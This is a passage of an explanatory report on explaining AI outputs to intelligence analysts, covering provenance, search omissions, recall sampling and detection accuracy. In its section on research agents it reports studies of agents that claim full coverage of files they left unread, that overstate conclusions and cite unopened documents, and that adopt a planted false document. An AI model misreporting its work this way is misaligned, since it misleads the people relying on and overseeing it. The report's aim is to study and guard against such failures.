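An error in one row of the table can also affect the rows below it. If the detector mistook a barge for a ship, the agent has explained the cargo of a ship that was never there. Its explanation could still be faithful, since it did draw on those reports in the way it described, and the forecast could rest on the same mistake. Someone who reads only the bottom row cannot notice the error. Even all nine answers together would not establish that the port authority closed the berth, and someone who never checked this could still get full marks on a test limited to the AI's behaviour.

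Uncertainty also differs by stage. The National Academies committee cites a scheme by Endsley and a colleague that separates uncertainty in the data, in what the data mean, in projections, and in whether a chosen action will work. In the port case, haze over the berth could make the data uncertain, reports that fit two kinds of cargo could make their meaning uncertain, and the weather could make the projection uncertain. A single confidence score on the final answer would combine these uncertainties, so the analyst would not know whether to ask for a better image, another source or a later forecast.

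### What goes into a single explanation

The nine questions do not specify how much each answer should contain. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, propose a single explanation with several layers, from which each recipient can open the ones they need. The recipients include the system's builders, the people who act on its output and the auditors who examine it afterwards.

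The first layer, traceability, ties the explanation to the model's internal states. The second, justification, relates features of the input to the output in terms a person can follow. The third, assurance, refers to the policies or concepts that would give a recipient confidence in the system's behaviour. Justification must link to traceability so that the readable explanation isn't wholly made up after the fact.

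Their example is a public market under video surveillance. Software detects what looks like violence, and the system then retrieves sound recordings, which contain rhythmic chanting. Someone who knows the region recognises a harmless ritual dance. For traceability, the system would show which movements in the video had looked violent. For justification, it would give the meaning it had inferred from the scene, if any. For assurance, it would show that it had considered both the harmless and the aggressive reading.

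In this case a person supplied the answer. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford, 2018) calls such a fact an "unknown known", meaning that the model can't handle it but the human knows it. An explanation that points to the movements and the chanting gives the local expert something to recognise, unlike a label reading "violence, 91%".

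Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, looked for the least an explanation can contain. They arrived at two parts. A situation model, *S*, is the set of features that someone has picked out of a situation, and relevance, *R*, is the reason for picking those features. If 1 is the explainer and 2 is the person receiving the explanation, the explanation works to the extent that

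*S*₁ ≈ *S*₂ and *R*₁ ≈ *R*₂

where ≈ stands for a partial and provisional match. Relevance may come from a single feature, a cluster of features, a belief about what causes what, or a policy that links situations to actions.

Baber and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise for intelligence analysts in which boxes travel by yacht and van. Different items of evidence describe the contents as "machine parts", "electricals" and shoeboxes of white powder. Two analysts can read these descriptions and disagree, one believing that they all refer to the same boxes and that the innocent labels are a cover, the other that there are three separate cargoes. Pointing to the words again would not help, because the analysts already agree on *S*. They have to argue about *R*, and perhaps ask for forensic reports on the boxes that police have recovered.

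By this standard, a heat map is only half an explanation, since it shows which features mattered but not why. Baber and colleagues argue that few current systems explain both, and that even fewer let the user dispute either. They want users to be able to challenge the features the system chose and test its reasons with counter-examples.

Baber and colleagues describe a road-traffic experiment that shows why the first kind of challenge is needed. Participants compared their own answers with a computer's, and often failed to notice that the computer's answer was about a different slip road. They tended to treat its answer as something to confirm, which Baber and colleagues consider especially risky when a system is right more than about 80% of the time.

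### Requirements for language-model systems

The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to language models comes from air traffic control. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) lists ten requirements for AI that supports people in safety-critical work. The system must itself perceive events as they happen, make sense of them and project what comes next. It must also keep a history, open its internal state to inspection, and record the path from data to output. The other four requirements are to estimate the operator's workload and attention, follow explicit rules about when to recommend or act, reconcile conflicting assessments from its parts, and monitor its own reliability.

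Hildebrandt then rates three designs against the ten requirements. By his ratings, a language model on its own has minimal ability to comprehend and project, and fails the other eight requirements. A model with document retrieval partly meets four of the ten. The third design combines several agents with a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them), and he rates it as able to meet all ten. He is rating what each design could do in principle, and the third design is the one whose architecture he presents in the paper. He describes the requirements themselves as proposed, not validated.

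The details are still useful because they let a reviewer trace a forecast back to the observation it started from. Each agent sends messages in a fixed format, with a confidence score, a time and references to its evidence. Someone tracing an error through the rows of the port table would need this information.

A supervisor agent that settles disagreements between other agents also suits air traffic controllers better than analysts. If one agent predicts a conflict between two aircraft in four minutes and another calculates that the conflict will resolve itself, the supervisor must detect the disagreement and settle it before anything reaches the controller, who has no time to do so. An analyst usually has more time, and the disagreement may be the most informative thing the system produced. If one agent interprets the reports as evidence of an arms delivery and another as evidence of a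 repair visit, the analyst should see both interpretations.

### Loops, frames and single answers

Analysts move back and forth between perception, reasoning and prediction. For example, a new report can change what they look for in the images. Chen and colleagues revised their model in 2018 partly to allow for this. In the new version, a change in an agent's plan alters its reasoning and projections, and the agent revises its plan when a projection fails. Preece and Cerutti also describe information flowing from prediction back to the sensors.

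Both revisions treat the stages as kinds of work that can recur, so explanations must stay available after the analyst has moved on. An analyst who goes back and rejects a detection also needs to see at once which conclusions and forecasts depended on it.

The data-frame model of sensemaking, which Klein and three colleagues published in 2007, raises a more serious difficulty because it implies that no one perceives first and reasons afterwards. It describes a continual exchange between data and a frame, which is a provisional account of what is going on. The frame guides what a person notices and counts as data, and the data lead the person to extend, question or replace the frame. For example, an analyst who suspects an arms delivery will notice crates on the quay that another analyst would pass over.

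The stages are still useful for sorting claims, though they don't describe how people think. "There is a ship at the berth" and "the ship is delivering arms" need different evidence, regardless of which the analyst thought of first. Baber and colleagues, who built their account on the data-frame model and used relevance as the frame, show that an explanation should also identify the frame the system used and let the analyst try another. For example, the analyst might ask which of the 4,000 reports would matter if the ship had come in for repairs, a question that a system can't answer if it only defends its own conclusion.

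A single language model may now handle perception, reasoning and prediction at once. Given the images and the reports, it can write that an arms ship is at the closed berth and will probably leave within three days. There is no separate detector output to check, and there are no messages between agents for a reviewer to read.

Hildebrandt proposes dividing the work among agents so that each step leaves a record. He acknowledges that the extra steps take time, and that agents built on the same underlying model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. He suggests that safety-critical systems may need different models for different agents.

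An analyst who receives the single answer can still check each claim separately. They can use the image to confirm or refute the claim about the ship, the reports to assess the claim about the arms, and the model's past forecasts to judge how much weight to give "probably". It is much harder to find out what the model did at each stage and why. If the analyst asks it to break the answer down afterwards, it will produce three tidy explanations, but there is no evidence that they describe how it reached the answer.

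## Explaining why data were selected or excluded

The analyst can check the claim that the ship is delivering arms against the 12 reports the agent cites. But if one of the other 3,988 reports is a dockyard's note about a broken propeller, the conclusion could be wrong even though all 12 citations are accurate. The police analysts interviewed for Pan, who used a much simpler tool, worried about omissions like this. Tools like the agent may also discourage the analyst from looking further. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors.

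### Seven places where a report can drop out

A report can disappear at any of seven points between the archive and the answer. The analyst's remedy depends on which point it was.

| Where reports drop out | What the system can record | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collections never searched | The archives searched, the known archives not searched, and the latest date in each | Ask for another search, or limit the claim to what the agent searched |
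| Access and legal limits | How many matching reports stayed closed, and under which rule | Apply for access, or ask a cleared colleague to look |
| Query wording | Every query as the agent ran it, with the number of results | Add missing names, spellings and languages |
| Ranking and cut-off | Each report's rank, and the rank at which the list stopped | Read a few reports from just below the cut-off |
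| Removal of duplicates | The matching rule, and which copy the system kept | Compare versions, and count independent sources |
| The model's context limit | Which passages reached the model | Run the agent again on the missing passages |
| Read but not cited | Every report opened, and a reason for leaving it out | Read the uncited reports for contrary evidence |

A search log covers only the archives the agent searched, so someone has to keep a separate list of those it cannot reach. Academic reviewers already publish the limits of their searches. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of ways to tie a model's text to evidence, searched nine databases and accepted only papers in English, and it warns that this may underrepresent research in other languages. An analyst watching a port where the dockers speak Turkish would want the same warning about Turkish sources.

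The system may know that a report exists but be unable to open it because of access limits. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a web research agent that stays out of pages behind paywalls and logins and obeys site owners' notices against automated visitors. In intelligence services, the limits are security compartments and legal restrictions. In both cases, the record should separate reports that did not match from reports that matched but could not be opened. A systematic review of AI in journalism, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, lists the second group as "reports not retrieved".

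Query wording is easier to fix, provided the system keeps every query exactly as the agent ran it. A search for "Berth 9" misses a report that mentions only "the north quay". The order of the queries also matters because, as *VeriTrace* acknowledges, early search results can bias what follows. If an agent's first results concern weapons, its next query may use words from those results. The record should also show why the agent stopped. *AgentOrchestra* (2025) describes an agent that searches until it finds a complete answer or reaches a preset number of rounds, and an analyst has less reason to trust a search that ran out of rounds.

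Ranking usually removes the most material. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which each search returns only the top *k* results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. Raising *k* brings in lower-ranked reports, but it doesn't recover a report that the agent passed over after seeing its snippet.

Removing duplicates can discard information an analyst needs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on testing language models, removed 527 of 2,734 records as duplicates, matching papers by permanent identifier, then by preprint number, then by title, first author and year. Intelligence reports are harder to match. Two nearly identical reports may come from one source who spoke to two officers, and keeping both as separate reports would make one source look like two. Or the later report may correct a date in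 the earlier one, and deleting it would leave only the wrong date. The system should group such reports and show which copy the agent read.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a search returns more than that, the software cuts passages or replaces them with summaries. A qualification on the last page of a report can be lost this way even though the log lists the report as read, so the log has to show which passages the software cut or summarized.

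The last gap is between the reports the agent read and those it cited. The agent read 40 reports, of which 30 are relevant, and cited 12. Even if all 12 are relevant, the answer omits another 18 relevant reports, and an analyst with an hour to spare should start with those. Some developers tell their agents to explain such choices. *SearchSwarm* (2026) instructs an agent that has compared several candidate answers to give "the specific reason each rejected one loses". The stated reason may not be the agent's actual reason, but the analyst can compare it with the evidence.

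### Exact methods for exact queries

Where a database query has selected the data, software can work out precisely which records were responsible. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two questions about an item in a result: why it is there, and where its values came from. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain the answer to "why" in terms of witnesses. A witness is a set of records that is enough, on its own, to put the item in the result. For a database *D*, a query *Q* and an item *t*, a set of records *W* ⊆ *D* is a witness if

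*t* ∈ *Q*(*W*)

Adding irrelevant records to a witness produces another witness, so there can be an enormous number of witnesses. Why-provenance keeps only a small set of these, which software can calculate from the query.

Cheney and colleagues give the example of a travel database queried for agencies that run boat tours. The result includes BayTours, which has the agency record *t*₁ and two boat tours, *t*₅ and *t*₆. The why-provenance is {{*t*₁, *t*₅}, {*t*₁, *t*₆}}, meaning that the agency record with either tour would have been enough to include BayTours. Lineage, a simpler method, gives the single set {*t*₁, *t*₅, *t*₆}, which doesn't show that one tour would have been enough.

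This difference matters when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose a query puts a ship on a watch list based on a customs record and an informant's report, and the informant is later found to be unreliable. The ship stays on the list if either source was enough on its own, but comes off if the query required both. Lineage would be the same in both cases.

Why-provenance identifies sets of records, called witnesses, that are sufficient to produce a result. How-provenance also describes how the query combined those records, including whether it used the same record twice. Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the query copied a value, which helps an analyst trace a wrong date. All three can change when someone rewrites a query, even if the results stay the same. Buneman and colleagues showed that the minimal witnesses, which contain no unnecessary records, do not change, so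 an auditor can safely compare those.

*Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) addresses the opposite problem, in which an item the user expected is missing. A query is a series of operations, such as filters and joins, and software can follow the missing item's data through them until it disappears. *To not miss the forest for the trees* (Diestelkämper and Herschel, 2021) notes that explanations naming the responsible operations have proved useful for debugging complex queries. In the port case, the software might show that the dockyard's note passed the filters for dates and the port's name but failed the filter for English, which the analyst can then remove.

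Other methods look for the data that would have produced the missing item. *PUG* (2018) explains why an item is absent from the result of a query *Q* by explaining why it is present in the complement, ¬*Q*, so the same program can explain both presence and absence. But the complement contains everything the query did not return, so someone must first decide which missing items to consider.

### Rankings and language models

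A search engine that ranks reports by a learned score has no filter to blame. It gave the missing report a score that was too low, and the analyst needs to know what would have raised it. Let *s*(*q*, *d*) be the score of report *d* for query *q*, and let *τ*(*q*) be the score of the last report above the cut-off. The agent never sees *d* if *s*(*q*, *d*) < *τ*(*q*). A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change, from *q* to *q*′, that would have let the report in:

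*s*(*q*′, *d*) ≥ *τ*(*q*′)

Software finds this change by adding, removing or swapping words in the query and running the search again. The analyst might learn that the dockyard's note ranked 212th for "arms delivery Berth 9" and would have ranked 31st if the query had included "repair". The software can also edit the note instead of the query, which might show that the note would have been selected if it had given the berth's number. Each trial requires another search. Several changes may work equally well, and the smallest is not always sensible.

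Once reports reach a language model, the analyst needs to know which of them affected the answer. ContextCite, a method that researchers at MIT published in 2024, applies Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's approach to whole passages. The software splits the model's input into *n* passages, deletes random selections of them, and fits a simple formula to how likely the model still is to produce the original statement:

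log-odds of the statement ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the software kept passage *i* and 0 if it removed it. The weight *w*ᵢ is the passage's attribution score. A high weight on an uncited report shows that the report influenced the answer. A weight near zero on a cited report suggests that it had little influence.

Unlike why-provenance, the weights can't show that either of two reports would have been enough for the statement, because the formula splits the credit between them. The method also needs many extra runs and access to the model's probabilities, which some vendors don't provide. It covers only the passages that entered the model, so it can't explain why other material was excluded earlier. Buyers will struggle to compare such tools. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* counted 300 evaluation metrics across 134 papers and found no settled terminology.

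### What research agents disclose about their searches

All of this depends on an accurate record of the search. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared search logs with citations in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models logged a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Google's Gemini models logged four and cited none. OpenAI's GPT-4o models logged two and cited two. These equal medians may not mean full disclosure, because 7% of the pages the GPT-4o models cited were not in their logs, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages.

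Newer models have replaced all of these, but an analyst still can't judge a log by how closely it matches the answer. Strauss and colleagues recommend that every vendor supply a standard trace of each retrieval step, with a permanent identifier for every document. They want publishers to be paid, but an analyst could use the same trace to find the uncited pages. They say the software to record it already exists.

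Research agents still differ in how much they disclose about their searches. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Tongyi Deep Research, a publicly available agent, provides its queries, the pages it retrieved, its intermediate summaries and its reasoning, while Gemini Deep Research provides only the web addresses it visited and a summary of what it retrieved. The paper's main experiments use Tongyi partly for this reason. An intelligence service could make a full trace a condition of purchase, but it would then have to store and protect a detailed record of what its analysts are looking for.

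An agent's own description of its search is unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. Every set fitted into the models' context windows, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it. Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with a claim of full coverage and another 27.5% did not mention the gap.

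The team had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents improved coverage but did not make the final reports more honest. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thoroughness, so the rates will not apply to every job. Still, the list of reports an agent opened should come from the software that records its actions, not from the agent.

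A complete log of one run may also make the selection of sources look more stable than it is. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes research tools producing markedly different reports when given the same prompt repeatedly. Claude cited 33 to 44 papers, Gemini 23 to 44, and ChatGPT 15 to 25. Running the port search three times and comparing the reports the system opened would show the analyst which ones turned up by luck, but it would cost three times as much.

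Reports that never turn up in any run are a separate problem. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scored three dedicated research systems between 35 and 49 on overall coverage, and all three did worse on breadth than on depth. An analyst should not assume that a detailed answer from such a system reflects a wide search.

### Contrary evidence the agent already had

Agents also lose evidence after finding it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined conclusions from seven systems. For each conclusion, one program searched the full text of the documents cited in the report for support, and another searched the same documents for anything that qualified or contradicted the conclusion. A model then scored the conclusion against this evidence from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the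 evidence allowed.

On every dataset, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more, and for Gemini Deep Research 85% to 93% did. The missing qualifications were in documents that the report itself cited. A human annotator checked a sample of the scores of 3 or more and agreed with only 62% of them, so the true rates may be lower. The questions were mostly about research topics, not ships.

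Many of these agents cited documents they had not opened. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A log should therefore record separately whether an agent saw a snippet of a report, opened the report and cited it, rather than just that the agent "used" it.

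Singha Roy and colleagues then tried giving the agents the full documents and instructing them to match their claims to the evidence. Each remedy helped a little on its own. Together they reduced the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. However, full documents are expensive to process. In a separate test, where the agents revised finished reports, extracts of the evidence for and against each claim worked at least as well as full documents and contained between a tenth and a fifth of the text, though the programs that make the extracts also cost money.

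An analyst's question can make omissions more likely. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that agents often dropped qualifications when a question asked them to choose, such as which of two methods looked more promising. "Is the ship delivering arms or grain?" also asks for a choice. Asking for the evidence for and against each cargo may get a more balanced answer, although the researchers did not test this.

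A single bad document can have a similar effect. *DRNOISE* (2026) put one plausible but false document among the material available to research agents. The agents often adopted its conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, sometimes after retrieving decisive evidence against it. Stronger verification recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy. Because an intelligence service's adversaries plant documents, the analyst needs to see which retrieved reports conflict, not just a complete list of them.

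The omission can be hard to spot in a summary. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of whether language models can judge research agents, edits an agent's notes on experiments with mice. It deletes the two strongest findings and leaves a remark that the search had mostly returned other material. The edited notes are still plausible, and only someone with the retrieved papers would know that the findings existed.

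### Estimating what the port search missed

A why-not question has to describe what is missing, so it can't uncover a report that the analyst has no reason to expect. A random sample can estimate how many such reports there are. The analyst draws 300 of the 3,960 unread reports at random, reads them and finds that 3 are relevant. If 1% of the sample is relevant, about 1% of all the unread reports should be too:

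estimated misses = (3 ÷ 300) × 3,960 ≈ 40

Recall is the share of all relevant reports that the agent found. It had found 30, so

estimated recall = 30 ÷ (30 + 40) ≈ 43%

Three is a small number to build on, and another sample might have contained one or six. A 95% interval shows how much this matters. Its lower limit is the rate at which a sample of 300 would contain three *or more* relevant reports only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.21%. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain three *or fewer* only 2.5% of the time, about 2.89%. Applied to 3,960 reports, these rates give between 8 and 115 misses:

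30 ÷ (30 + 8) ≈ 79%  and  30 ÷ (30 + 115) ≈ 21%

The agent may have found four-fifths of the relevant reports or only a fifth. More than half are probably still unread, so the analyst can't tell a decision-maker that the reporting consistently points to arms.

The content of the three new reports matters more than the percentage, because each represents about 13 similar unread reports. If all three describe an engine repair, the conclusion about arms is doubtful even if recall is 79%. If they repeat what the agent already found, the conclusion is more secure, but other unread reports could still contradict it. The analyst should also find out why the search missed the three reports, correct the queries and run the agent again. Checking that run requires a fresh sample, because the analyst has now tuned the queries to the old one.

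At two minutes a report, the sample takes ten hours to read. A sample of 1,200 with the same 1% of relevant reports would narrow the interval to about 30% to 59%, but would take forty hours. Even if none of the 300 had been relevant, the analyst could be 95% confident only that there were no more than about 39 misses, so recall could still be as low as 43%.

Mistakes in reading the sample also have a large effect. The estimated recall would fall to 36% if the analyst had overlooked a fourth relevant report, and rise to 53% if one of the three was not relevant. Having a second model read the sample would save time, but that model might overlook the same reports as the agent.

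*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), guidance on using language models to select studies, recommends that reviewers report "Lost Evidence", the share of relevant items that the process wrongly rejected, with a confidence interval from a random sample. Lost Evidence was 57% in the port case. The paper also recommends deciding in advance how much loss is acceptable, given the consequences of missing something. An analyst who sets the limit after seeing the result will be tempted to accept whatever loss the agent produced.

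Without a sample, the analyst could not have told from the screen that the search had missed relevant reports. Three-quarters of the reports the agent read were relevant, which made the search look good. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of AI in writing medical guidelines, cites semantic search tools with the same problem. About 88% of what they returned was relevant, but they found only 40% of the relevant material.

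### What reviewers and litigators already do

Systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a question, already publish counts of what they excluded. PRISMA 2020, the usual reporting standard, has 27 items and includes a flow diagram. The diagram in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents safe, starts with 89 records. The reviewers removed 18 duplicates, rejected 24 papers on their titles and abstracts, and read the other 47. They kept 38 of these and rejected nine: three had no accessible content, three did not apply to agents' plans, two used a language model only incidentally, and one repeated data from another study.

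A diagram for the port might show that 3,610 of the 4,000 reports matched no query, 70 were duplicates, and 280 ranked too low or had snippets that the agent passed over. The other 40 reached the agent, and 12 of those appeared in the answer. These figures are invented, but an agent's log could supply real ones. The analyst could also use the real figures to improve the sample by reading a larger share of the near misses (the 280 here), where relevant reports are more likely, as long as the calculation weights each group by its size.

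Software can produce the diagram automatically. *PARIS* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that carry out a systematic review. The system logs every query with its count, gives a reason for each exclusion and builds the diagram from the log. Its developers judged that it strongly supports the search and selection items but does not help judge the risk of bias in the studies. They also found that a checkpoint for human approval is useful only if the researcher uses it.

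Standards for such systems are appearing. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* offers a checklist for disclosing AI use. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) goes further, calling for stronger validation wherever AI can change what a search retrieves or excludes, and wherever errors are hard to reconstruct or reverse. Both conditions apply to the port agent.

In US litigation, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case, and lawyers often use software to do it. A common check is to sample the documents the software rejected and measure the share that are relevant, which lawyers call the elusion rate. In the port case, recall is only about 43% even though the elusion rate is 1%, because 1% of the large rejected pile is more than the 30 reports the agent found. An analyst who receives an elusion rate should always ask for the size of the rejected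 pile too.

In litigation, the opposing side wants the missing documents and can challenge the search in court. Readers of a systematic review can often repeat its search. Nobody outside the intelligence service can challenge or repeat the search behind the port report, so a reviewer inside the service has to challenge it as an opposing party would.

### Reasons a system cannot give

Explaining why data were excluded can reveal the information the exclusion is meant to protect. A notice that the system withheld four reports about Berth 9 reveals that the service has a source with access to Berth 9. If the notice gave only the number of reports, an analyst could still identify the berth by asking about each one and comparing the numbers. A standard notice on every answer that restricted material may exist would reveal nothing, but analysts would soon stop reading it.

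van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *To Know What You Do Not Know*, describe how this affects analysts who track cyberattacks. They routinely build on findings from data that they cannot share or even see. When analysts A and B each pass a finding to analyst C, C has no formal way to judge the uncertainty of the original sources. C may not even know whether A and B relied on the same informant.

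van Gerwen and colleagues propose attaching a provenance trail to each finding. The trail would record the information, the process that produced it and the person or machine responsible, along with a structured description of the uncertainty. This is a research plan and not a working system. They acknowledge that the two frameworks they want to combine deal in statements that are either true or false, which suits uncertain information badly.

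A service could also show some people more of the reason than others. The analyst would see a neutral code, while a cleared reviewer would see the full record and could confirm to the analyst that A and B share a source, without naming the source. Similarly, a party in a US court that withholds a document containing confidential legal advice must describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim of confidentiality, without disclosing the advice. The cleared reviewer's check takes time, though, and an answer that arrives after a week is useless if the ship sails within 72 hours.

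A log can't list reports that nobody wrote. If the only satellite images of the berth were taken in the morning, the absence of cranes unloading at night is not evidence against a delivery. Provenance methods and random samples don't help, because both work only on data that exist. The analyst has to ask what signs an arms delivery would have produced, such as night-time unloading or guards on the quay, and whether the service could have observed them. Answering this requires a record of when and where the service was collecting, which someone has to keep up to date and protect. Baber and colleagues point out that the person managing data collection is likely to need a different explanation than the analyst does. In this case, the collection manager needs to know which missing observation would most help establish whether arms were delivered.

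Other explanations are far too long to read. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2020) gives the example of an analyst at Airbnb who wants to know why a search found no shared rooms in one Seattle neighbourhood on one night. In a toy database of six listings, 2,160 combinations of values could have produced a shared room and did not. In the full database, there are about 15 trillion. An explanation that gave just one of them, such as that listing 8403 was not available at $130, would be true but would not satisfy the analyst's manager.

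Lee and colleagues group the failures into patterns. In the toy database, one pattern is that every shared room in an apartment was unavailable that night at any price. This is short and useful, but in the full database the same pattern accounts for only 12.8% of the failures. A handful of patterns can't be brief, complete and detailed all at once, and the software has to estimate them from a sample because the full list is too long to generate. *High-Level Why-Not Explanations using Ontologies* (2014) similarly uses general concepts to explain why an answer is missing.

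In the port example, one pattern might be that 2,900 of the 3,610 reports that matched no query are from before the berth closed. The analyst can decide in a few seconds whether that is a good reason to exclude them, and then open a few of the other 710.

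## Explaining detections, matches and transcripts

The first output in the port case is a box around a shape in a satellite image, with the label "ship". Face-recognition software produces a similar output when it matches a face from a quayside camera to a photograph in a database, as does speech-recognition software when it transcribes an intercepted call. In all three cases, the analyst can usually still look at or listen to the original. An explanation at the perception stage can therefore refer the analyst to the original, which an explanation of a forecast cannot do.

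The analyst needs to be able to check four things about each output.

| What to check | Ship detection | Face match | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence lies | The marked region, in the full original image | Both original photographs, and the areas that raised or lowered the score | The seconds of audio behind each word |
| How good the input was | Date, resolution, haze and viewing angle | Pose, lighting, and any other faces in the frame | Noise, overlapping voices and dialect |
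| What it could be confused with | A moored barge, or a crane on the quay | The next-best candidates | Other words that fit the sound |
| How often such outputs are right now | The share of recent flags that people confirmed | The share of recent matches that people confirmed, for a database of this size | The error rate on similar recordings, with names and numbers counted separately |

Input quality depends partly on whether someone is interfering with the input. Preece and Cerutti write that military operations involve noisy and incomplete data, and adversaries who use deception to defeat algorithms. If a crew hangs netting over a deck, the image may be sharp but still unlike anything the detector was trained on.

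Uncertainty is harder to see in a transcript than in an image, because every word appears in the same type. If a caller could have said either "fifteen crates" or "fifty crates", the analyst needs to see both possibilities and a link that plays those two seconds of audio. An overall error rate doesn't help much, because even when 95% of the words are right, most of the mistakes may be in the names and numbers. An analyst who doesn't speak the language will need a linguist to listen to the recording.

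### How often a flag is right

Suppose the detector examines 10,000 images, of which 20 show a ship at the closed berth. It flags 90% of the images that show a ship (its sensitivity, also called recall) and 1% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate).

true flags = 0.90 × 20 = 18

false flags = 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

share of flags that are right = 18 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 15%

This detector labels 99% of the images correctly, yet about 85% of its flags are wrong, because almost all the images show an empty berth. It wrongly flags 1% of those 9,980 images, or about 100, and correctly flags 90% of the other 20, or 18.

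The explanation must give the 15%, because the analyst has a flag and wants to know whether there is a ship. It must also give the date of that measurement and the kind of images used. It should leave out the 99%, since a detector that never flagged anything would score even higher.

The sensitivity and the false-alarm rate belong in the explanation too, because the analyst may know something the detector does not. A flag is 90 times as likely when there is a ship as when there isn't (0.90 ÷ 0.01), so

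odds of a ship after the flag = 90 × odds of a ship before it

Without other information, the odds before the flag are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The flag raises them to 90 to 499, or about 15% again. But if a reliable source has reported that a ship was due that night, the analyst might already put the chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The same flag then raises the odds to 90 to 9, or about 91%. An analyst who knew only the 15% figure would be much too sceptical of the flag.

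The base rate, here 20 in 10,000, is the hardest figure to supply because nobody knows it in advance. A service can do without it by having people check recent flags. If they confirm 18 out of 118, about 15% of flags are correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 23%. Checking flags doesn't measure sensitivity, though, and checking unflagged images would be slow. Only 2 of the 9,882 show a ship, so a reviewer would expect to look through nearly 5,000 to find one. Sensitivity has to be measured on images known to show ships, taken in similar weather and from a similar angle.

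These figures can vary widely between sites. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 34% and 53% of the flags were right, depending on the classifier and the site. At Stanford, one classifier's sensitivity to edema (excess fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1%, although it still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well. The cut-off for raising a flag did not suit the new images. A detector moved to a new port or satellite needs the same kind of local test.

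### Boxes, heat maps and similar examples

Marking a region is the simplest way to explain a detection. The detector outputs a box's coordinates, label and score, and the software draws the box on the image. The analyst can then check that spot in a few seconds to see whether something is there. But the box does not show why the detector labeled the object "ship" rather than "barge".

A saliency map is another name for the heat map described earlier, which software can make by covering parts of the image one at a time. A faster way is to calculate the gradient, which is how much the score *S* would change if each pixel of the image *x* changed very slightly:

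*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*

Gradient maps tend to be speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works with coarser patterns inside the network:

1. The network's last image-processing layer turns the picture into a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some pattern the network has learned.
2. The software gives each grid *A*ₖ a weight *w*ₖ, based on how much the "ship" score depends on that grid.
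3. It adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the original image.

*map* = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

One of Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers reduced an X-ray 320 pixels wide to a grid ten cells wide, so each cell covered a block of 32 by 32 pixels. At that resolution, a highlighted area over the berth might not show whether the classifier responded to a hull or to the crane beside it.

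Even a sharper map would not show how the detector behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, models that behave very differently can receive the same attribution. A map might give the haze over the berth the same importance for two detectors, even though more haze would raise one detector's score and lower the other's. Someone has to change the haze in the image and run the detector again to find out which way its score moves.

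Example-based explanations show the analyst other images that the model treats as similar. The model represents each image as a list of numbers, and the software finds the stored images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. If the five nearest images are three cargo ships and two barges, the analyst learns that the model might be confusing cargo ships with barges. The examples don't show why the model treats the images as similar, which could be because of the shape of the hull or merely the same camera angle.

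### Do saliency maps reflect the model?

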